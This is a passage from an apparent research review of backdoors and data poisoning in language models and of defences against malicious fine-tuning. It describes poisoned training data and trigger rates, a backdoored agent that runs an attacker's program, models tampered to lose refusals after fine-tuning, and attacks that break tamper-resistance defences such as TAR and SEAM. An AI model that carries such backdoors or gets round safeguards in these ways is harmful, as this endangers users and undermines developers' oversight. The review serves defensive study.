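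They ran similar tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. As a harmless stand-in, the attack trained the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. It needed 50 to 90 poisoned samples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The victim's settings mattered more than the size of the dataset. Raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned samples needed from 90 to 20.

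*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar count from a separate experiment. Its dataset had 24,500 samples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. When 90 of those refusals (2%) were poisoned, the attack succeeded over 90% of the time with the trigger present.

These backdoors are simple. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training data, rather than getting enough of them in, because someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer.

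However, getting poisoned text into pre-training data may not be very hard. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public discussion pages, where anyone can add text to somebody else's site. They built a method to estimate how much of this text would survive web crawling and developers' later filtering, and concluded that posting on such pages is a feasible way to poison pre-training data.

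### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the attack fails without clean data, so the number of poisoned samples is not always the only thing that matters.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up another model's habits from such data if both started from the same weights. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 lists, and it never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

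Longer training does not explain the change, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Clarke and colleagues propose that the model has to work out what the German habit goes with. In the poisoned samples, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model can attribute the habit to either, and training favours the task because it is the more prominent of the two. Clean samples have the task without the habit, which leaves only the name. They express this in a formula for the share $T$ of the habit that carries over to ordinary conversation:

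$$T = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to tie the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned samples alone give $T = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean samples raises $T$ to 0.76. With only 500 poisoned samples and the same clean data, $T$ is 0.25, because adding clean data does not shrink the term $c/n_p$.

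The experiments show a similar minimum, with Qwen3-8B beginning to learn the habit at about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the habit's rate fell back to zero.

Mixing other data with the poisoned samples also strengthened the attack in tests that didn't use lists of numbers. A small digit-recognition network misread 9.8% of images with a certain patch after training on the poisoned set, and 60.5% after Clarke and colleagues added correctly labelled images of the same digits without the patch. In another test, the poisoned samples showed a model cheating on its tasks under instructions to do so. Qwen3-8B trained on those samples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the same instructions, only slightly more than the original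 model's 4.3%. The rate was 15.7% when the cheating samples made up only a fifth of the data.

This result is more compatible with Souly and colleagues' findings than it seems. For every poisoned request in their Llama experiments, they included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, so every dataset already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. Dilution also does not always help an attacker. Emergent misalignment from insecure code, which needs no trigger, weakened when other researchers mixed in harmless samples. But a company that trains a test model on a suspicious batch of data, finds nothing wrong and then mixes the batch into its main dataset could get a backdoor that the test missed. How often this would happen in practice is unknown, because Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and most of their planted behaviors were harmless.

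### Does a backdoor survive further training?

An attacker who plants a backdoor in pre-training data succeeds only if the backdoor lasts through everything the developer does to the model afterward. Results conflict on whether it does.

Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors mostly did not last. When they continued training Pythia on clean text, its rate of switching to German fell slowly. When they trained it to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, the rate dropped almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such samples greatly weakened the backdoor without eliminating it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean training on people's preferences between answers also switched off a backdoor from the previous training stage.

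Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got a very different result. They pre-trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then made each into an agent that types commands into a computer. All the later training, which included supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, was clean. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a folder path, which could appear in a user's own request. These are the success rates after all the training, with the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

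| Weights in the model | Company name in a folder path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if it ran the harmful command even once, so their rates look higher than what a single user would see on one try. An agent with an independent 8% chance of running the command on each try would score about 93%. Still, the poisoned agents practically never ran it without a trigger, and agents with clean pre-training never ran it at all. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

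The difference in persistence may come from whether the later training targeted the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained directly against it, since their stand-in for safety training corrected answers in German. Hu and colleagues used clean data unrelated to the trigger or the command, so their training didn't correct the association. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted is in the same position as Hu and colleagues. (Hu and colleagues cite the earlier study as another case of backdoors that survived later training, but Souly and colleagues report the opposite.)

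The number of documents was also much larger, since 0.1% is about 500,000 documents in this experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command for 1.4% of requests with the rare string, in a single training run. A run with 20 times as many documents scored 0.8%, so differences at this level are mostly noise. The 250-document figure therefore holds for a simple behaviour that researchers measured straight after pre-training. An attack that has to survive later training and end in a harmful action seems to need far more documents, at least in models this small. The rise with model size makes this less reassuring, though results from three sizes below 5 billion weights are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

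### Tampering with the model itself

A supplier of tampered models has to allow for the victim changing the weights again. Earlier attacks solved this in different ways.

In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Ji, Zhang and colleagues altered networks that other people use as ready-made components for extracting features, so that systems built on them would misjudge one chosen input, such as a particular patient's scan, and otherwise work normally. The attacker did not need to know how the victim would build the rest of the system.

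In *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Yao, Li and colleagues gave the victim a model with an incomplete backdoor, which linked a trigger to a class that the model did not yet have. Suppose the class is the face of a company's future chief executive. Nobody can set off the backdoor in the original network, which lacks that label. Once the company adds its new chief executive to the system through transfer learning, anyone who wears the trigger can pass for that person.

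In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered a pre-trained language model so that a backdoor would remain after the victim fine-tuned it to classify text, for instance to detect spam. If a text contained certain rare words, those words then determined how the model classified it.

Each of these attacks either has to survive fine-tuning or is completed by it, and the attacker still needs a particular input to reach the finished system.

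### Behaviour that harmless fine-tuning sets off

In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) used fine-tuning itself as the trigger. They produced language models that behaved well when users downloaded them but badly after users fine-tuned them on their own harmless data. They call the method FAB, for finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors. It needs no special word or picture to trigger the bad behavior, and the attacker has nothing left to do after publishing the model.

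The idea comes from meta-learning. MAML looks for starting weights that become good at a new task after a little training, and FAB looks for starting weights that become harmful after a little training. In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ D(\theta, \theta_0) + L_{\text{harm}}\big(F(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta_0$ is a normal model and $D$ measures how differently the two models answer. $F(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model with those weights shows the planted behaviour. The first term keeps the published model looking normal. The second makes sure that it doesn't stay normal. Since the attacker can't know what data a victim will use, Gloaguen and colleagues simulated fine-tuning on general instructions, and also trained the behaviour to appear after random disturbances of the weights.

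In the most serious of their three tests, the researchers tampered with two of Meta's safety-trained models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, so that later fine-tuning would make them stop refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on four ordinary datasets, as a victim would. They did the same with untampered copies, because harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals by itself. A judge model assessed how often each model gave harmful answers.

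| Fine-tuning data | 1B, untampered | 1B, tampered | 3B, untampered | 3B, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 14.2% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 10.6% | 51.5% | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 32.6% | 82.8% | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 19.8% | 93.0% | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 8.8% | 73.6% | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the tampered 3-billion-weight model looked slightly safer than the original. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it gave harmful answers to 94.7% of the requests, compared with 24.2% for the untampered copy. Someone who only wanted a better mathematics tutor would have had no reason to suspect the model, and testing its mathematics would not have revealed the tampering.

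The other two behaviours gave less consistent results. One was advertising, in which the model mentioned a fast-food chain in its answers. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the advertising rate rose from 0.3% to 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics, but only to 0.6% after fine-tuning on general instructions, because the ordinary answers in that data trained the behaviour away again. The third behaviour was refusing harmless requests. It reached at most 25.2% in the main tests, probably because most fine-tuning data teaches a model to answer. But under one of the other attack settings tried on Phi-2, the average refusal rate rose from 5.0% before fine-tuning to 83.4% after fine-tuning on mathematics. Gloaguen and colleagues also combined their method with an ordinary backdoor. After fine-tuning on programming data, that model advertised in 68.1% of answers when the prompt contained a keyword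 and in 0.1% when it did not.

The tampered models lost some ability. The 3-billion-weight model without dormant refusals kept most of its general knowledge, but its score on a school mathematics test fell from 68.5 to 56.4 and its programming score fell from 56.7 to 42.7. A careful user might notice losses of that size. But the researchers also made a tampered model that was better than the original at Galician, a language few models handle well, so a good score on the task a user cares about is no evidence that a model is safe to build on.

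### How much depends on the victim's settings

Gloaguen and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the attack is robust to the user's choices. They took the 1-billion-weight model with the advertising habit, varied how the victim trained it, and measured how often it advertised afterwards.

| How the victim fine-tunes | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
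| Standard settings of the study | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA instead of all the weights | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| A fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |

The advertising habit survived long training fairly well, but with LoRA or a different learning rate it stayed below 10% in every case and was sometimes almost absent. Many users fine-tune with LoRA because it takes less compute, so they would have avoided most of this attack's effect. These tests did not cover the loss of refusals, which was a much stronger effect. It may hold up better under other settings because the victim's own training already weakens refusals.

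An attacker may also accept a low success rate. If thousands of people download a model and the behaviour appears for one in ten of them, the attack still reaches hundreds of people.

The other main limit is model size. Repeatedly simulating the victim's training takes much more computing than ordinary fine-tuning, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion weights. There is no direct evidence on whether larger models would be harder or easier to prepare this way.

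### What a user can check

A user can start by checking where a model came from. They can download it from the original developer's account instead of using a stranger's improved copy, and compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. A match means that nobody has altered the file since its release, but it doesn't show that the developer was honest or that nobody had poisoned the developer's data. Adapters need the same checks, since they change a model's behaviour just as new weights do.

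Users should also run safety tests after fine-tuning, rather than rely on the published results for the model they started from. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so a user can test for it early in a long training run. A high rate of harmful answers does not by itself show tampering, since even the untampered Llama-3.2-3B had a rate of 24% after training on mathematics. Users can check by fine-tuning a trusted copy of the model on the same data in the same way. A large gap between the two models suggests tampering, while a similar rise in both suggests the ordinary damage that fine-tuning does.

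A check that needs less computation is to disturb a model's weights before it is fine-tuned. Gloaguen and colleagues found that this could bring out the planted behaviour early. When they compressed the tampered 1-billion-weight model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, the advertising rate rose from 0.3% to 91.8%. Compression to 8 bits had no effect. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99.1%. They tried this only with the advertising habit, and on an attack that was not designed to withstand it, so failing to bring out a planted behaviour is weaker evidence than bringing one out.

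None of these checks will reliably find a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the user would have to guess the trigger. For an agent that can run commands, Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring its actions instead, since it must eventually try to run the harmful command, whatever the trigger is. The user can confine the agent to an isolated machine, allow only certain commands, or require a person's approval for risky ones.

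People who collect training data from others can record who supplied each sample, so that they can remove a source and retrain if something goes wrong. Companies that fine-tune models for customers can also screen the samples. Given the results of Clarke and colleagues, they have to test a model trained on the full mixture, not just the doubtful batch by itself. The test prompts have to include whatever distinguishes the doubtful samples, such as a name, a template or a line of instructions that appears nowhere else in the data.

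## Can a model be trained to resist malicious fine-tuning?

An attacker can use simulated fine-tuning to prepare a model that turns harmful later. Defenders had already tried the same technique to make models resist malicious fine-tuning. They simulate an attack during training, measure how harmful the attacked copy has become, and adjust the starting weights so that the attack fails but the model keeps its harmless abilities. Several teams have reported models that withstood hundreds of steps or more of malicious fine-tuning. Other researchers tested these defences and broke most of them, often just by repeating the attack or changing its settings. The defences offer some protection against weak attacks, but they sometimes make the model much less capable.

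### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training a model so that it stays useful for its intended tasks but gives an attacker no head start on a harmful one. They define the head start that pre-training gives an attacker with $n$ samples as

$$E_n(\theta) = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

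Here $D_n$ is the attacker's dataset, $f$ a way of fine-tuning, $M$ the resulting performance on the harmful task, and $\theta_r$ a set of random weights. The attacker uses the best method he can find for both the pre-trained and the random weights. If $E_n$ is zero, starting from the pre-trained network gives him no advantage over training one from scratch.

Their method uses the two loops of MAML but reverses a sign. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop then changes the starting weights to minimize

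$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the weights after $k$ steps of the simulated attack. MAML would add the loss after adaptation. Subtracting it favours starting weights from which the attack goes badly, and the first term stops the model from losing its useful ability as well.

Henderson and colleagues tested this on a very small language model that read people's biographies. The useful task was to name each person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify their gender, as a stand-in for a tool that a government might use to pick out a minority. The researchers replaced every "he" and "she" with "they", because otherwise even an untrained network learned the harmful task from ten samples. An attacker who could try 50 combinations of settings did about as badly with the protected model as with random weights.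 An older method, which removed information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning, gave no protection. Simulating only 16 fine-tuning steps protected the model against attackers who took up to 1,000.

Defining failure for the attacker is harder than it looks. On a yes-or-no task, a model with the highest possible loss gets every answer wrong, so the attacker can reverse its answers to get them all right. Henderson and colleagues had to let their simulated attacker do this too.

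Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied the same approach to image classifiers and image generators, with up to 50 rounds of simulated fine-tuning. They report that, across three ways of fine-tuning and five training algorithms, fine-tuning a protected model for a forbidden task took about as much work as training a new one, or more. The usual loss for a classifier has no upper limit, so pushing up the attacker's loss made training unstable. One of their solutions was to train the attacked copy to give every class the same probability.

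Someone who wants a small image classifier can realistically train one from scratch, but hardly any attacker could afford to do that for a large language model. A defence that made malicious fine-tuning of a language model as hard as training one from scratch would therefore stop nearly all attackers.

### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the method to a language model with 8 billion weights. They call it TAR, for tampering attack resistance. Its main purpose is to keep a model from using knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The developer first scrambles the model's activations for text on hazardous subjects, which an attacker could easily undo. TAR then tries to make this safeguard last by solving

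$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $a$ is a simulated attack drawn from a collection $A$, $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after that attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over attacks. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model still does badly on the hazardous text $D_{\text{TR}}$. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model still predicts the harmless text $D_{\text{retain}}$ well and its activations on that text have barely changed. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between resistance and ability.

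Each simulated attack lasted 64 steps, and the outer loop ran 750 times. Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the loss 64 steps later would take too much computation. TAR therefore computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the starting weights, a shortcut also used with MAML.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. When they maximized the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. They got better results by making the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible. With this change, the simulated attacks eventually failed over all 64 steps.

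They then ran up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and tested the models on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, but are not dangerous themselves. Random guessing would get about 25% right. The table compares TAR with RMU, an ordinary method for removing knowledge from a model.

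| Subject | Unprotected model | RMU, after the attacks | TAR, before | TAR, after the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On these figures, TAR stopped attackers from recovering most of the knowledge, while RMU stopped very little of the recovery. The protected models' accuracy on other exam subjects fell by 10.6 points on average. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five kinds of malicious fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts worked 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack. Tamirisa and colleagues also say that resistance varied when the attacker used LoRA-style methods or learning rates unlike those in the simulations.

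### Slowing the attacker down

The network with two weights shows what such a defence can achieve and why the learning rate matters. Fine-tuning changes only $v$, and each step closes a fraction $\alpha g^2x^2$ of the gap between the output and the target. Meta-learning raises $g$, so a defender instead lowers it in the harmful part of the output, in this example to 0.3.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $x = 1$, one step then closes $0.1 \times 0.09$, or 0.9%, of the harmful gap. After $n$ steps, a fraction $0.991^n$ of the gap remains, so closing 90% of it takes about 255 steps, compared with one step at $g = 3$. But an attacker who multiplies the learning rate by 10 closes 9% per step and needs about 25 steps. Multiplying the rate by 100 reduces this to one step.

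A high learning rate may damage the model's useful abilities. If the harmless part has $g = 3$ and the attacker's samples also train that part, a learning rate of 1 makes each step overshoot its target by eight times the remaining gap, so the error grows with every step. Training is stable only while $\alpha g^2$ is below 2, so here $\alpha$ must be below about 0.22. Just under that limit, closing 90% of the harmful gap takes about 116 steps. The defence therefore works better when harmful training unavoidably disturbs useful abilities.

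*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng et al., 2026) studies the problem in general and finds a weakness in every way of slowing an attacker that it considers. One way, which SOPHON attempts, is to find starting weights that trap the attacker's training in a bad solution, but such traps are rare in deep networks and extremely hard to find, and training with some added randomness can escape them. Moving the starting weights further from harmful ones has not worked well either, because a pre-trained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. If the defender flattens the loss, as the small $g$ does, the attacker can use a higher learning rate.

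The opposite approach is to make the loss so steep in some direction that only tiny learning rates are stable. If another part of the output has $g = 30$, the learning rate must stay below about 0.0022, and at 0.002, closing 90% of the harmful gap takes about 12,800 steps. Rosati and colleagues built a method that does this to real models by enlarging certain components of a layer's weights and inserting a second layer that cancels the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. Preparing ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds. However, the method also slows harmless fine-tuning.

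They prove that it also fails against a knowledgeable attacker. In the two-weight network, the output depends only on the product $g \cdot v$, so anyone who holds the weights can change $g$ to speed up learning and adjust $v$ to keep the output the same. The general result covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. An attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore fast training, and the only drawback is that the model grows in proportion to its original size.

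Their measurements on TAR resemble the toy example. They fine-tuned a TAR-protected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recover its knowledge of biology. At the lowest learning rate they tried, its WMDP score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps, apparently the limit of the test. At ten times that learning rate, it reached 63.8% after about 66 steps. RMU, which has no special resistance to fine-tuning, failed after about 30 steps at the higher rate, so TAR made the attack roughly twice as long.

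### Making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that earlier defences only make attacks harder, because harmful samples still provide a useful training signal. With their method, SEAM, an attacker can still fine-tune the model, but doing so damages its general ability.

It does this by changing how two slopes relate to each other. Let $g_a$ be the slope of the loss on harmful samples and $g_b$ the slope on harmless ones. An attacker's step moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, this changes the harmless loss by about

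$$-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta\, \lVert g_a\rVert\, \lVert g_b\rVert \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

If the two slopes point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and the model gets better at both tasks. If they point in opposing directions, the cosine is negative and every gain on the harmful task raises the harmless loss. With a cosine of −0.5, slopes of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds about 0.05 to it. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine as low as possible:

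$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The first term makes harmful answers less probable, so an attacker has to take more training steps and does more damage to the model in the process. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also turned out to preserve its general ability. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two terms.

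Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect extends to other kinds of harm. They built the defence for Llama-2-7B with samples from seven categories of harm, then attacked the defended model with 1,000 samples from seven other categories. The harmfulness score here is a classifier's average rating of the answers, and ability is the average score on four general tests.

| Attacker's learning rate | Ordinary model: harmfulness | Ordinary model: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
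|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Lowest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 2.5 times the lowest | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 5 times | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 10 times | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Raising the learning rate to compensate for a small $g$ left the attacker worse off. At the highest rate, the model scored close to chance on some tests. Fine-tuning for harmless tasks still worked about as well as on the ordinary model, and SEAM had lowered the model's ability by less than one point before any fine-tuning.

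Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its ability is above 30. They report that no attack in their main series compromised the model, but by that rule the attack with the lowest learning rate in the table narrowly did. The attacked model was still much less harmful than the ordinary model.

An attacker might also try to preserve the model's ability by mixing in harmless samples. When a fifth of the samples were harmful, the ordinary model's harmfulness rose to 76.6 and the SEAM model's to 9.5. The SEAM model kept its ability, so here it resisted the attack without self-destructing. Wang and colleagues tried a few other attacks designed with the defence in mind. They list stronger ones as future work, especially attacks that aim at one harmful task while preserving the model's ability.

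### Preparing a model for a small dose of harm

Two further defences change the safety training itself. They mainly defend against a customer of a fine-tuning service who slips harmful samples into an ordinary dataset, a weaker attacker than the one TAR and SEAM are designed to resist.

*Vaccine* (2024) starts from the observation that harmful fine-tuning shifts the model's activations even for requests it had learned to refuse. The remedy is to practise refusing while something disturbs the activations. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write the disturbance to a layer's activations $h$ as

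$$\tilde h = h + \rho\, \frac{\nabla_h L}{\lVert \nabla_h L \rVert}$$

where $L$ is the loss on a refusal and $\rho$ limits the size of the shift. The shift points in the direction that harms the refusal most. A model that can still refuse under it should also tolerate the smaller shifts that a few harmful samples cause.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a change to the weights instead. With $f$ as the safety-training loss and $h$ now as the loss on harmful answers, Booster minimizes

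$$f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\Big(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\Big)\right)$$

The bracket measures how much an attacker would gain from one step. If the harmful loss is 3.0 now and would be 2.4 after the step, the gain is 0.6, and the model is trained to shrink this gain. This is meta-learning with a single-step inner loop. Each update takes three passes through the model, but the method needs no extra work when customers fine-tune the model later. Huang and colleagues report that the method lowered average harmfulness by up to 17 points more than Vaccine and 20 points more than RepNoise, which pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise.

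For a small step, the bracketed term is about $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$, so Booster mostly makes the harmful loss flatter around the starting weights. This resembles lowering $g$ in the two-weight network, and a higher learning rate or more steps should weaken the protection in the same way.

Akram and colleagues found that combining Vaccine and Booster produced the least harmful text of the methods they compared, while Booster alone kept the most refusals, at 50%. But they ran each method once, on ten prompts, so 50% means five refusals, and they say the difference might not hold up.

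### What independent testers found

TAR's developers had tested their defense against dozens of attacks, and RepNoise's developers had tested theirs with up to 10,000 harmful samples. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran the teams' own attacks on the protected models that both teams had published.

Qi, Wei and colleagues broke both RepNoise and TAR with hardly any changes to the original tests. The original test of RepNoise had always presented the samples in the same order. They shuffled the samples and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful run was about as harmful as an attack on the unprotected model. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the other brought the biology score to about 45%. When Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each attack five times,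 the most successful run of each exceeded 60%.

An average over several runs hides this weakness, because an attacker can keep only the best result. If an attack works 30% of the time, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Small changes to the training settings then made the attack on TAR succeed reliably. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that in the failed attacks, the first few steps produced enormous updates that wrecked the model, and that training that began more steadily avoided them. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss partly so that the defence would last beyond the first few steps, but the published model evidently still relied on those steps. Fine-tuning on harmless biology text also recovered much of the hazardous knowledge. The TAR paper had claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, according to Qi, Wei and colleagues, but the revised version claims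 hundreds.

They also found much more damage to the model's abilities than the developers had. TAR cut the model's score in school mathematics from 74.4% to 4.8% and its programming score from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. It also answered more harmful requests on other subjects, and the rate on one test rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. The developers had measured general ability mainly with multiple-choice questions, where the model's score fell by about ten points.

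TamperBench tests more defences and gives the attacker more freedom. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of them versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than a tenth. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT.

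TAR did best of the five defences, with a worst-case score of about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected model. But before any attack, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The limit on lost ability was measured from this reduced accuracy, so an attack on TAR could count as a success even if it left the model with an accuracy of only 0.16. Its harmful answers may therefore have been less useful than the score of 0.76 suggests, but the lost accuracy would also make the model less useful to honest users.

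This part of TamperBench measures refusals, for which TAR's developers had claimed only a modest gain. Their main claim was about hazardous knowledge, and the results of Rosati and of Qi, Wei and colleagues are a fairer test of it.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster and SDD each left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the figure for the unprotected model. SDD is meant to make a model deteriorate under malicious fine-tuning, as is SEAM, which TamperBench did not include. T-Vaccine, a later version of Vaccine, was among the worst. It and another defence cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70.

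The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful samples. The researchers tuned each defence against this attack, then searched again for the best attack settings. Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered the score of the pre-trained version of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, every configuration scored at least 0.82.

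### Attacks without any fine-tuning

All these defences prepare the model for an attacker who fine-tunes it. Kuo and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, tested TAR and SEAM against an attack that removes the direction in the model's activations that controls refusal, which takes a simple edit to the weights and no training. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer to requests from three public test sets after this edit.

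| Test set | Ordinary model | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection, because attackers can avoid its trap by not following the slope of the harmful loss. TAR held up better, perhaps because it changes the model's activations more. However, Kuo and colleagues report two different figures for TAR on HarmBench, 33% in one table and 77% in another, for what they describe as the same search.

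The figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, so they overstate how well a single attempt would do. When the researchers chose one variant in advance by testing it on other requests, SEAM still gave harmful answers to 58% of requests in BeaverTails and 84% in AdvBench, but only 8% in HarmBench. The researchers also trained the protected models themselves, using shorter simulated attacks for TAR than its developers had, so the original versions might resist the attack somewhat better.

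Another attack that needs no training is to start the model's answer with a few compliant words. It had little effect on the 8-billion-weight models, where it raised SEAM's rate on BeaverTails from 2% to 6%. On the 3-billion-weight version, it raised the rate from 3% to 20%, and to 80% when combined with the edit.

These attacks work because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a separate study that includes a self-destructive Llama-3.2-1B, likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, since people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or activations with much less effort. Kuo and colleagues suggest adding the edit to the simulated attacks during safety training. This lowered attack success rates by 10% to 20%, but a reduction of that size would still leave the rate against SEAM very high. A developer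 could also filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so the model has less of it to recover.

### Is it enough to raise the attacker's costs?

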